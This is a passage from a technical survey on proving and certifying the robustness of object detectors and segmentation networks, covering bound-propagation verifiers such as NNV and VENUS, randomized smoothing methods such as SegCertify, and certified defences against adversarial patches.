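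The difficulty of a proof depends less on the network's parameter count than on how many input values vary and by how much. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of those queries change only a single pixel. Cohen and colleagues verified most of their runway boxes with 196,608 input values varying, but at a noise level of only 0.0004.

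Outside the competition, developers of practical detectors have tended to avoid full verification. *ROSAR* uses adversarial attacks to look for failures in its YOLOX sonar detector because it judges full verification of networks that large to be infeasible in most cases with limited resources. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020) computes bounds only for the last layers, starting from the features produced by the backbone, the large first part of the detector. These bounds hold for a given change in the features, and relating them to changes in the sensor data would still require bounds on the backbone.

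### Verifying non-maximum suppression

*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the usual algorithm for non-maximum suppression (NMS). The algorithm discards all boxes below a confidence threshold and sorts the rest by score. It then repeatedly moves the highest-scoring box to the output and deletes every remaining box that overlaps it too much, until no boxes remain.

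Suppose a verifier has already bounded the coordinates and score of every candidate over the perturbation set. Candidate i is certain to survive if its score never falls below the confidence threshold and no other candidate can delete it. Candidate j cannot delete i if at least one of these statements is true:

- The highest possible score of j is below the confidence threshold.
- The highest possible score of j is below the lowest possible score of i.
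- The highest possible IoU of the two boxes is below the NMS threshold.

This takes 844 simple comparisons for each candidate of the reduced YOLOv2, but it often fails because detectors tend to put several nearly identical boxes on one object. Suppose three boxes on the same pedestrian have scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75, and each score can move up or down by 0.03. The third box can reach 0.78 while the first falls to 0.77 and the second to 0.75, so any of the three could rank first, in which case the other two are deleted. One box always survives, but no particular box is certain to. Checking every possible order soon becomes impractical, since ten boxes with overlapping score ranges can be ordered in up to 3,628,800 ways.

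A verifier can avoid this by treating the boxes as a group. A candidate is good if its IoU with the true box is at least t for every x in X. The output always contains a good box if, for every x in X, at least one good candidate scores above the confidence threshold and no candidate that isn't good can delete a good one. This holds because only a higher-scoring box could delete the highest-scoring good candidate, and no such box is good, so the second condition prevents the deletion. That condition may fail when two pedestrians stand close together, and the detector may then actually lose one of them.

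These checks take little computation, but they are useful only if the bounds on scores and coordinates are tight, and tight bounds are hard to obtain for a full-size detector. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate the bounds instead. They aim to show that small perturbations do not make a detected object disappear. They first estimate the range of each output under randomly distributed perturbations, then formally verify NMS within those ranges, and finally tighten the results.

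The proof for the NMS step is formal, but it applies to the network only if the estimated ranges contain the network's outputs, which is known only with a certain probability. The guarantee for the whole pipeline is therefore probabilistic, which lets the method in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* scale to YOLO models of practical size. The same NMS step should give a deterministic proof if the ranges come from a sound verifier, but Cohen and colleagues still listed both NMS and YOLO as future work in 2024.

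### Why two-stage detectors are harder

None of the proofs described so far covers a two-stage detector. YOLO predicts all boxes and classes in a single pass, while a two-stage detector uses one network to propose regions and another to examine them. The detector first computes a feature map from the image, and a region proposal network scores possible object locations on it. NMS then removes redundant proposals (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026). The detector keeps the best remaining proposals, and region pooling cuts the matching features out of the map and resizes each cut-out to a fixed grid. The second network classifies each region and adjusts its box, and a final round of NMS removes duplicates.

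The first obstacle is the ranking of the proposals. A small change in the image can change which proposals the detector keeps, and so which regions the second network processes. If 100 proposals have overlapping score ranges and only 50 places remain, there are about 10²⁹ possible selections. The verifier can avoid listing them by assuming that any of the 100 might be kept and bounding the second network's output for each. This could be enough to prove that no new box appears. But to prove that the object is still found, the verifier generally needs to show that some suitable proposal is always kept. The first round of NMS makes this harder because it may discard any proposal close to the object in favor of a near-duplicate.

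Region pooling causes a different problem, because the positions at which it samples the feature map depend on the image. Suppose pooling interpolates between two neighbouring cells with values 2 and 8. If the sampling position can be anywhere from 30% to 70% of the way from the first cell to the second, the result can be anything from 3.8 to 6.2, even if the features themselves do not change. When the features also vary, the interpolation multiplies two uncertain numbers, which forces the verifier to use looser bounds. Bounding each sampling position separately also ignores the fact that they all move together. The second network then has to be verified over a much larger set of inputs than it can actually receive.

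Software support for detector operations is also a problem. Agate, an entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, could not handle operations whose output shape depends on the input, such as dynamic slicing. Detectors that keep a varying number of regions or boxes may need such operations. The benchmark networks do not need them because they end at a raw output of fixed size.

Cohen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a landing system proposed by the company Daedalean. Its first network finds the runway, the system crops the image around the resulting box, and a second network locates the runway's four corners in the crop. Other researchers had already verified a network for the second stage, so they combined the two sets of results by taking the smaller tolerated perturbation. For noise, the first network's property held on all test images up to 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the second network's up to 10⁻⁸, so the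 bound for the system was 10⁻⁸. They call this combination "naive". It doesn't account for noise moving the first network's box, which also shifts and resizes the crop, because the proofs for the second network cover only noise, brightness and contrast.

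## How are segmentation networks verified layer by layer, and up to what size?

A proof about a segmentation network's raw scores is also a proof about the labels it outputs, because the network has no candidate boxes to rank or delete. The difficulty is the number of scores. *Semantic Segmentation*, a documentation page for the star-set tool NNV, gives the example of a 128 × 128 image with 11 classes, for which a network computes 180,224 scores. To prove every label, a verifier has to show for each of the 16,384 pixels that one score stays above the other ten.

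NNV is a MATLAB toolbox developed mainly at Vanderbilt University. It works through a network one layer at a time, computing a set that contains every output the layer can produce. For images, it stores these sets as ImageStars.

### An ImageStar, step by step

An ImageStar is a star set whose centre and directions are images. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* calls the centre the anchor and the directions the generators.

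For example, suppose a 2 × 2 grey image has pixel values (3, 2) in its top row and (3, 1) in its bottom row, and the top-left value can vary by up to 2 in either direction. The anchor is the image itself. Only one generator is needed, with a 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its weight α ranges from −2 to 2.

Suppose the first layer applies two edge-detecting filters. One subtracts the top-right pixel from the top-left pixel, and the other subtracts the bottom-left pixel from the top-left pixel. Each filter fits in the image only once, so the output is a single pixel with two values. The filters turn the anchor into (3 − 2, 3 − 3) = (1, 0) and the generator into (1, 1), so the output set is (1, 0) + α(1, 1), with α still between −2 and 2.

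The verifier runs the convolution once on the anchor, including any constant term, and once on each generator without it. This loses no precision, but the time and memory required grow with the number of generators. A brightness change needs one generator, an image of ones. Independent noise on every pixel of a 64 × 84 image needs 5,376 generators, each as large as the current layer's output. In a layer with 64 channels at that resolution, the generators would hold about 1.85 billion numbers, or 7.4 gigabytes at four bytes each.

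ReLU is where the two methods part. In the example, the first value, 1 + α, ranges from −1 to 3 and the second, α, from −2 to 2, so both neurons are undecided. The exact method cuts the set into three pieces:

| Range of α | First value | Second value | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | 1 + α | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 + α | α | 1 |

A fourth piece, with the first neuron off and the second on, would require α to be both below −1 and above 0, so the verifier drops it.

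The approximate method keeps one set and replaces the two values with new variables β₁ and β₂, each confined to a triangle:

β₁ ≥ 0, β₁ ≥ 1 + α, β₁ ≤ ¾(α + 2)

β₂ ≥ 0, β₂ ≥ α, β₂ ≤ ½(α + 2)

Suppose the last layer scores "kerb" as β₁ − β₂ and gives "road" a fixed score of 1.25. The exact method shows that the kerb score never exceeds 1, which proves that the pixel is road. The approximate method allows kerb scores from −0.5 to 1.5, so it reports the pixel as unknown. At α = 0, for example, its inequalities allow β₁ = 1.5 and β₂ = 0, although β₁ is really 1. Plain intervals would allow scores from −2 to 3.

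The exact method is more precise but can take much longer. *NNV* compares the two methods on 45 of the small ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. For one property, the exact method took 1,371 seconds, proved the property for 42 networks and found violations in the other three. The approximate method took 52 seconds and proved the property for 29.

### Pooling, upsampling and skip connections

Segmentation networks usually shrink the image to recognise what is in it, then enlarge the result to label every pixel. Max pooling, a common way to shrink the image, keeps the largest value in each small window. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* gives an example in which only two pixels in a window can be the largest. One is fixed at 3 and the other equals 4 + α, with α again between −2 and 2. The exact method splits the set at α = −1, where the two pixels are equal.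 With 2 × 2 windows, each of the N output values can have four candidates, so the method may produce 4ᴺ pieces.

The approximate method adds a variable β with β ≥ 3, β ≥ 4 + α and β ≤ 6. This is looser than the ReLU triangle because the upper limit does not depend on α. At α = −2 the true maximum is 3, but β can still be 6. Average pooling avoids this problem because an average is a weighted sum and therefore linear, as is batch normalisation in a trained network.

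Segmentation networks use transposed and dilated convolutions especially often. Transposed convolution enlarges an image by multiplying a filter by each input value and writing the results into a larger grid. With a 2 × 2 filter whose rows are (1, 2) and (0, 1), an input of 1 + α becomes a patch with rows (1 + α, 2 + 2α) and (0, 1 + α), so a single α still describes all four values. Dilated convolution spreads a filter's weights apart, so that a 3 × 3 filter can cover a 5 × 5 area with nine weights. Both operations are linear, so verification can handle them exactly, but they make later layers require more computation. Doubling an image's width and height gives the next ReLU layer four times as many neurons, and a network that uses dilation instead of shrinking the image has to apply every ReLU at full resolution.

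U-Nets, a widely used family of segmentation networks, also have skip connections, which copy an early layer's output and attach it to a later layer's. *Quantifying Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Networks Using TensorStars* (Stuart and Duggirala, 2025) describes two ways to join the corresponding star sets. The verifier can keep the weights the sets share, or it can give one set new weights. New weights loosen the bounds, as plain intervals do, because the verifier no longer tracks how the two sets vary together.

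### Relaxed reachability

The verifier must compute the range of each neuron's input before it can draw a triangle. Finding the tightest range that an ImageStar allows means solving two linear programs per neuron, one for the lowest value and one for the highest. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* estimates that this would take about 10 hours for a layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values, at 0.01 seconds per program. NNV therefore first makes a quick estimate of each range from the variables' individual limits, ignoring the inequalities that link them. It skips the linear programs for any neuron that this estimate shows is always on or always off.

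*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) adds a setting that lets the user skip a chosen share of the remaining linear programs and use the quick estimates instead. In NNV, this setting is the relaxation factor, which ranges from 0 (most precise) to 1 (fastest).

The earlier example shows how skipping a linear program can lose precision. Suppose another neuron receives β₁ − β₂ + 1. Linear programs give a range of 0.5 to 2.5, so the neuron is always on and needs no new variable. The quick estimate uses only the facts that β₁ lies between 0 and 3 and β₂ between 0 and 2, which gives a range of −1 to 4. Because this range includes both negative and positive values, the verifier has to treat the neuron as undecided and add a variable and a triangle. The result is still sound, because the wider range contains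 the true one, but more pixels may end up unknown.

Tran and colleagues found that relaxation can greatly reduce verification time when the ReLU layers take up most of it. They also advise designers to enlarge images with transposed convolution, shrink them with average pooling and use as few ReLU layers as possible. In their experiments, such networks were accurate, more robust and easier to verify. This fits the calculations above, since two of the three recommendations replace or remove layers that add variables.

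### Proofs for digits and kidneys

Tran and colleagues tested their method on networks that label handwritten digits from datasets including M2NIST, which contains 64 × 84 greyscale images with up to three non-overlapping digits. *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, 2023) reports that these networks had 22 layers.

*Benchmark*, by Pal, Lee and Johnson, reuses five of the networks and adds three. The M2NIST networks label at least 96.6% of pixels correctly, but their mean IoU is only 0.62 to 0.83. The perturbation darkens pixels brighter than 150 out of 255 by one level. Pal and colleagues applied NNV's approximate method to 100 single-digit images of 28 × 28 pixels, letting the perturbation affect at most one to five pixels. Judging by their plots, NNV left on average no more than about 0.12 of the 784 pixel labels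 without a proof.

They also report robustness sensitivity, the number of output pixels without a proof divided by the number of attacked input pixels. It averaged between 0.01 and 0.03, far less than one unproven output pixel per attacked pixel. This is a strong result, but for a very small attack. Five pixels can change by one brightness level while the other 779 stay fixed, whereas noise in a real camera affects every pixel.

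Stuart and Duggirala moved to three-dimensional scans, using a U-Net that marks the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) belonging to a kidney. A graphics processor and parallel ReLU calculations made their method ten times faster. They report that minor perturbations changed no labels, but that altering less than 3% of the input voxels could change the kidney segmentation by up to 20%. Their method calculates lower and upper estimates of such changes, and an upper estimate can include voxels whose labels never change.

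### A U-Net with two million parameters

The largest network with a stated size in these proofs comes from aviation. Boeing trained a U-Net with 75 layers, about two million parameters and about 1.6 million nonlinear elements to help an autonomous aircraft land. The network takes a greyscale camera image, reduced from 4000 × 3096 pixels to 112 × 112, and produces a heatmap for each of 16 runway points, such as the corners. The brightest pixel in each heatmap marks the point's estimated position, and a separate algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from all 16.

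Kouvaros and colleagues verified it with an extended version of VENUS, a complete verifier that combines bound propagation with branch and bound. VENUS first computes loose, fast bounds to find ReLUs that are always on or always off, which leaves fewer for the slower, tighter methods. If branching does not settle a query, VENUS passes the remaining cases to a mixed-integer solver. The property requires all 16 brightest pixels to stay where they were in the original image. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 20 random images, with a limit of three hours per query.

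| Perturbation | Largest change | Proven | Violated | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.0005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻¹³ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 10⁻⁸ | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 of the 255 steps, which covers some real variation in lighting. The contrast figures are presumably changes from a factor of 1, since multiplying an image by 0.05 would make it almost black.

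The noise proofs are far weaker, since VENUS proved nothing for noise above 10⁻⁸. Shrinking the photograph merges nearly 1,000 camera pixels into one. If it averages them, changing a single camera pixel by one grey level changes the merged pixel by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, 400 times that limit. Cohen and colleagues used the same limit for the second stage of their runway system, so they probably relied on the VENUS result.

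Proofs at larger noise levels are possible when fewer pixels vary. Kouvaros and colleagues also restricted the noise to rectangles around the key points. With rectangles of size 2, they proved the property for every image at a noise level of 0.01, but with rectangles of size 64 they proved it for none. If size 2 means 2 × 2 pixels, at most 64 of the 12,544 input values varied in the size 2 proofs.

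The property requires only that a heatmap's peak stay in place, so the rest of the heatmap can change. It can also fail because the peak moves by one pixel, which might barely affect the aircraft's estimated position. These results therefore show that a verifier can handle a U-Net of this size, but not that it can verify a complete map of pixel labels.

### Do deterministic methods scale to segmentation?

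Hashemi and colleagues, who develop the tool NNV, write that computing reachable sets quickly becomes infeasible for large models or high-dimensional outputs, and describe segmentation as a particularly difficult case. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which presents the latest version of the tool, states, "High-dimensional semantic segmentation defeats exact verification." The new version adds a conformal mode for such networks.

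NNV's documentation reports that both α,β-CROWN and NNV's star-set method ran out of memory on a group of segmentation networks with 5.5 to 65.9 million parameters. The group includes networks for street scenes, but also a 6.8-million-parameter network for M2NIST, whose 64 × 84 images are no larger than those Tran and colleagues used. Verification can therefore run out of memory even when the images are small.

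Star-set proofs are possible even for networks with many parameters. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* verified VGG classifiers for small input sets. The memory that star sets need depends on the number of generators in the initial perturbation, the number of undecided neurons, which add more generators, and the size of each layer's output.

VENUS, a complete verifier, settled all 120 brightness and contrast queries on Boeing's U-Net, which has 12,544 input pixels. This shows that Tumlin and colleagues' statement is too broad for perturbations that vary a single number. Their statement does agree with the results for noise on every pixel. At a noise level of 0.001, VENUS proved nothing for any of the 20 images and timed out on 12 of them.

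Brightness changes are easier to verify than independent noise because a verifier can split the brightness range, as with the two varying inputs of CCTSDB-YOLO. A range from −0.05 to 0.05 splits into 1,000 intervals as wide as the smallest brightness range in the table. Few neurons are likely to be undecided within each interval, so the bounds stay tight and an ImageStar needs few generators. Splitting might allow brightness proofs on networks larger than Boeing's, provided that the anchor, generators and bounds for one interval fit in memory. Independent noise has far too many varying inputs for a verifier to split.

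## What does randomized smoothing certify for detectors and segmentation networks?

Randomized smoothing can certify a network of any size against changes to every pixel at once, because it needs only the network's outputs on noisy copies of the image. It computes no bounds inside the network, so undecided neurons and generators do not limit it. However, the certificate holds only with a preset confidence.

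Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the classifier on many such noisy copies of the image, and takes a majority vote. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical σ of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 grey levels, so the copies are very grainy. Two slightly different images produce noisy copies with nearly the same distribution, which limits how far the vote can shift between them. Suppose a class wins a share p of the votes at image x. At any image within ℓ2 distance ε of x, its share is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The class is guaranteed to keep its majority while this bound exceeds one half, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published this result in 2019. With σ = 0.25 and p = 84.1%, the radius is 0.25.

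### Medians for box coordinates

A box coordinate has no majority, because every noisy copy may give a slightly different value. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead, and present the result as the first certified defence for object detectors. Their theorem limits how far an attacker can move the median. For every change δ with an ℓ2 norm below ε,

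Q(Φ(−ε/σ)) ≤ median at x + δ ≤ Q(Φ(ε/σ)),

where Q(p) is the value below which a share p of the noisy outputs at x lie.

If σ and ε are both 0.25, the two limits are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. For example, if the detector places the left edge of a pedestrian's box at pixel 212 or lower in 84.1% of the noisy copies, then by the bound on vote shares it does the same in at least half of the noisy copies of any image within 0.25 of the original. The median for that image therefore cannot exceed 212. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

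The mean would give much weaker bounds than the median, because a few extreme outputs can move the mean a long way. The known bound for the mean therefore depends on the whole range of possible outputs. For a coordinate that can range from 0 to 640 and has a smoothed value of 320, this bound allows anything from 102 to 538, even if every noisy copy gave a value between 318 and 322. The median would stay within that narrower range.

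The true percentiles are unknown, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies of each image, leaving enough margin for each limit to be correct with 99.999% confidence. For the 84.1st percentile, they take roughly the 1,750th smallest value instead of the 1,683rd. An image with 20 boxes has 200 such limits, a lower and an upper one for each box's four coordinates and class label, so the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 0.2%.

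### Turning a list of boxes into fixed slots

The theorem applies to one number at a time, but a detector outputs a list of boxes whose length and order can change with the noise. Chiang and colleagues convert the list into a fixed set of slots, each holding four coordinates and a label, and fill unused slots with infinity.

The order of the boxes affects how useful the limits are. Suppose a street scene has a cyclist on the left and a van on the right, and the detector finds both in 60% of the noisy copies and only the van in the other 40%. If the boxes are sorted from left to right, the first slot holds the cyclist when both are found and the van otherwise. The slot's 15.9th percentile comes from the cyclist and its 84.1st from the van, so the limits are useless for both.

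Sorting the boxes into separate bins by class fixes this for the van, which now has the first slot in its own bin in every copy. The cyclist still gets no certificate, because 40% of the values in its slot are infinite and, at this radius, a slot has to contain a box in at least 84.1% of the copies. Chiang and colleagues also bin the boxes by position, in a 3 × 3 grid, and sort those within each bin by their centres.

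Once every coordinate has limits, they look for the lowest possible IoU with the true box by checking the 16 extreme boxes. They certify the label only if its lower and upper limits are equal. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues later used the same 16-box check with deterministic limits.

Because smoothing treats the detector as a black box, the certificate also covers non-maximum suppression. Smoothing also applies to two-stage detectors, which are hard to verify deterministically, and could in principle apply to networks that fuse camera and lidar data.

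### How many objects are certified?

Chiang and colleagues tested three detectors on 5,000 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, with σ = 0.25 and a radius of 0.36. The table gives average precision (AP), which summarises precision and recall across confidence thresholds. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5. Certified AP is a lower bound on the AP under attack.

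| Detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

These figures were obtained with a denoiser, a network that removes much of the noise before the detector runs. Without it, YOLOv3's smoothed AP fell to about 9.5% and its certified AP to 0.4%. The detectors were trained only on ordinary images, so they performed badly on very noisy ones.

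Chiang and colleagues also varied the radius when they tested YOLOv3 on 500 images with a high confidence threshold of 0.8. Certified recall is the share of real objects with a certifiably correct box. Certified precision is the number of these boxes divided by the largest number of boxes that any allowed perturbation could produce.

| Radius | Percentiles for σ = 0.25 | Certified precision | Certified recall |
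|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 63.1% | 13.5% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 41.4% | 10.8% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 28.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 15.8% | 6.8% |

Without any attack, the smoothed detector had a precision of 89.3% and a recall of 16.1% at this threshold, so it missed about five of every six objects. About two thirds of the objects it found had a certificate at radius 0.25. At lower confidence thresholds, the detector finds more objects but also outputs more boxes that may not be real. In the full test at radius 0.36, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.1 raised certified recall from 11.4% to 14.7% but lowered certified precision from 29.7% to 10.1%.

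The certificates probably understate the smoothed detector's robustness. An attack within the certified radius reduced recall by only 1.1%, but it estimated each step from five noise samples, and a stronger attack might do more damage. Part of the gap between certified and measured robustness may come from bounding each coordinate separately, which also loosens the deterministic IoU proofs. Even so, Chiang and colleagues say the certified AP is far below what real applications need.

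### A vote for every pixel

Segmentation suits smoothing better than detection because the output always has the same pixels in the same order. Each pass over a noisy copy of the image gives one class vote for every pixel. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) explain in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* why the two obvious ways of using these votes fail.

One way to apply randomized smoothing to segmentation is to treat the whole label map as a single class and find the map the network produces most often across noisy copies of the image. Suppose noise changes each pixel's label independently with a probability of one in a million. For an image of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels, every label would then stay unchanged in only 12% of the copies, so no map would have a majority. The other way is to certify each pixel separately and report the smallest radius, but a single unstable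 pixel can reduce that radius to zero.

Fischer and colleagues avoid both problems by letting the smoothed network abstain. Their algorithm, SegCertify, works as follows:

1. It runs the network on a few noisy copies (10 in their experiments) and takes each pixel's most common class as a guess.
2. It runs the network on a larger set of fresh copies, such as 100, and counts the votes for the guessed class.
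3. For each pixel, it tests whether the true vote share of that class exceeds a threshold τ. If the evidence is too weak, the pixel gets no label.
4. It reports one radius, σΦ⁻¹(τ), for all the remaining pixels.

With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.17 at τ = 0.75 and 0.41 at τ = 0.95, but more pixels fail the test at the higher τ. An attacker who spreads a change of either size evenly over such an image alters each pixel by far less than one grey level.

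At the edge of the certified radius, a vote share just above 0.75 can fall to just above 0.5. The leading class stays the same, but a system that applies the 0.75 threshold again will abstain. The paper's theorem states that the thresholded output also stays the same, which is a stronger claim than the bound on vote shares supports. An attacker might therefore be able to remove the label from a pedestrian's pixels, though not change it to "road". Ruling out this removal at the same threshold and a radius of 0.17 would require a vote share of at least 91.1% on the original image.

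### Can two million tests hold at once?

Testing each pixel with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error could produce about 2,097 false certificates in an image of 2,097,152 pixels. The Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of any error in the image to at most 0.001 by allowing each pixel an error probability of 0.001/2,097,152, or about 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. This works because the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound).

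The arithmetic of smoothing does not support the 2025 argument by Hashemi and colleagues that the union bound explains why probabilistic methods for classifiers generally do not scale to segmentation. If a class's true vote share is at most 0.75, the chance that it wins all n votes is at most 0.75ⁿ. This chance falls below 0.001 at 25 votes, which is enough for one pixel. All 2,097,152 pixels need 75 unanimous votes, which bring the chance below 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.001 divided by the number of pixels. Four times as many pixels would need 80. The pixels can share the same noisy copies, because the union bound does not require independent tests.

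The correction removes some certificates, since most votes are not unanimous. With 100 copies, a pixel tested alone needs 89 votes to pass, while a pixel in the full image needs 98. A pixel with a true share of 90% would almost always fail in the full image, even though it is well above the threshold. Using 1,000 copies would lower the required share to about 83%.

Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest error probability with 0.001/N, where N is the number of pixels, the next smallest with 0.001/(N − 1), and so on until a test fails. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, switching to Bonferroni increased abstentions by at most 0.3 percentage points in most settings and by 1.7 points in one. Most pixels seem to have vote shares far from the threshold, so the choice of correction makes little difference.

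The union bound is a much greater obstacle to conformal methods that treat each pixel separately. A conformal error rate of 1 in k requires at least k − 1 samples, so reaching 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pixel would take about 2.1 billion samples.

An error of 0.001 per image is still high for a vehicle, because at 30 frames per second it would allow up to 108 falsely certified frames an hour. Reducing the error to one in a billion per frame takes 123 unanimous votes instead of 75.

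### Results on street scenes

Fischer and colleagues trained HRNetV2, a standard segmentation network, on noisy images with σ = 0.25 and tested it on 100 Cityscapes images of 2,048 × 1,024 pixels. They also tried shrinking each noisy image before segmentation and enlarging the result afterwards. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of pixels with a correct and certified label, and half size means half the width and half the height. The quarter-size row uses τ = 0.95 and 500 votes, and the other rows use τ = 0.75 and 100 votes.

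| Network input | σ | Radius | Certified accuracy | Mean IoU | Abstained | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.59 | 11% | 93 |
| Full size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34% | 0.06 | 40% | 92 |
| Half size | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88% | 0.54 | 6% | 76 |
| Half size | 0.50 | 0.34 | 86% | 0.54 | 10% | 76 |
| Quarter size | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77% | 0.38 | 20% | 230 |

Shrinking the image helps considerably at σ = 0.5 because it removes part of the noise. If each pixel of the half-size image is the average of four, the noise drops from 0.5 to 0.25, the level used in training. Shrinking also loses detail, which probably explains the lower mean IoU at σ = 0.25.

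These results cover a full-size network on full-size street scenes, a scale that no deterministic method described so far has reached. The 88% is also stricter than the robustness value researchers use with NNV, because it counts only correct labels.

### Coarser labels and cleaner images

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, found that SegCertify abstained on 19.3% of the pixels at object boundaries in Cityscapes, but only 5.1% of other pixels. The votes for boundary pixels often split between related classes. If the network labels a pixel "car" in 55 noisy copies of an image and "truck" in the other 45, neither class comes near the threshold, although all 100 labels are types of vehicle.

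AdaptiveCertify can give an ambiguous pixel the label "vehicle" instead of a more specific one such as "bus". It arranges the classes in a hierarchy, in which a bus is a vehicle and a vehicle is a dynamic obstacle. It uses a first set of noisy copies of the image to estimate how close each pixel's two leading classes are. The closer they are, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then counts votes on fresh copies, because choosing the label and testing it on the same votes would invalidate the test.

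On 100 Cityscapes images, this reduced abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% overall and from 19.3% to 13.7% at boundaries. On ACDC, which contains driving scenes in adverse conditions, abstentions fell from 21.8% to 16.4%. Because coarser labels are less informative, Anani and colleagues also score each correct label by how specific it is. With 19 classes, an exact label scores 1 and a label covering two classes scores 0.76. The average score on Cityscapes rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, so the extra certificates add little information by this measure.

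These broader labels may be worth more to a planner, which has to avoid the object whether it is a car or a truck. The hierarchy doesn't help with every class. "Road" has no broader group, so an uncertain road pixel still gets no label.

In *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models*, Laousy, Araujo and colleagues (2023) instead try to remove the noise from each noisy copy before segmenting it. They use a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. The certificate remains valid because it applies to the denoiser and the segmentation network together.

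On full-size Cityscapes images with σ = 0.5, adding the denoiser to the noise-trained HRNet raised certified accuracy from 34% to 55%. Certified accuracy was 65% when the denoiser was paired with a 571-million-parameter vision transformer trained without noisy images. At σ = 0.25, however, the two combinations reached only 70% and 77%, compared with 88% for SegCertify alone. The denoiser works on 256 × 256 pixel images, so it loses most of the detail in a street scene. It also increased the time per image with HRNet from 93 to 131 seconds.

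Laousy and colleagues describe their results as state of the art, but they compare them with SegCertify's full-size results. SegCertify's half-size version had already reached 86% at the same noise level and radius, while their diffusion method reached 65%. The denoiser's main advantage on street scenes is therefore that it works with a segmentation network trained in the ordinary way.

The denoiser has to run in a single step. Running it in many small steps, as an image generator normally does, lowered the transformer's certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 from 65% to 52%. In one example image, the repeated steps removed a flower pot and a person reading. A denoiser that can remove people is a poor choice for a car, although the effect would be visible in the votes if it happened in only some of the copies.

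### Masks against adversarial patches

Smoothing certifies predictions against small changes to the whole image. A sticker on a road sign or a printed pattern on a jacket makes large changes to a small part of the image, and an attacker can design such a patch to make a detector miss an object. *DetectorGuard* and *ObjectSeeker* certify detectors against these hiding attacks. *DetectorGuard* (2021) adapts patch-resistant image classifiers and presents the first provable defence against such attacks.

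*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs an ordinary detector on altered copies of the image, as smoothing does, but uses masks instead of noise. It draws evenly spaced horizontal and vertical lines across the image. For each line, it runs the detector twice, blacking out a different side each time. Ten lines in each direction would give 40 masked copies.

Suppose an adversarial patch covers a pedestrian's legs. Blacking out everything below a horizontal line just above the patch produces a copy of the image that the patch cannot affect, so the detector's output on that copy is the same with or without the attack. If the detector can recognise the pedestrian's upper body, it finds the pedestrian in that copy whatever the patch looks like.

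The certificate needs no statistics because the certification procedure checks, for a labelled object, every patch position the stated attack allows. At each position, it tests whether a suitable masked copy still reveals the object. A second step merges duplicate boxes from different copies while preserving the guarantee. The result is deterministic, like a proof from a sound verifier, but requires no bounds on the network.

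The property is weaker than the IoU properties for detectors because it doesn't limit the size of the predicted box. It requires only a box with the correct class that covers more than a set share of the true box, so a "pedestrian" box around the entire image would satisfy it for a pedestrian. The guarantee also covers only a single patch, and it applies to missed objects, not to phantom objects that a patch creates.

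According to Xiang and colleagues, *DetectorGuard* certified only about 30% of the objects in the VOC dataset and 10% of those in COCO, even when the patch covered 1% of the image and was far from the object. Their own method certified two to six times as many objects on VOC, COCO and the driving dataset KITTI, an improvement of about 10 to 40 percentage points. Its performance on images without patches fell by about one point, far less than with median smoothing.

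### What the vehicle would have to run

The certificate covers only the smoothed network, so the car has to create the noisy copies and take the vote or median for every frame. The same is true of the masked copies.

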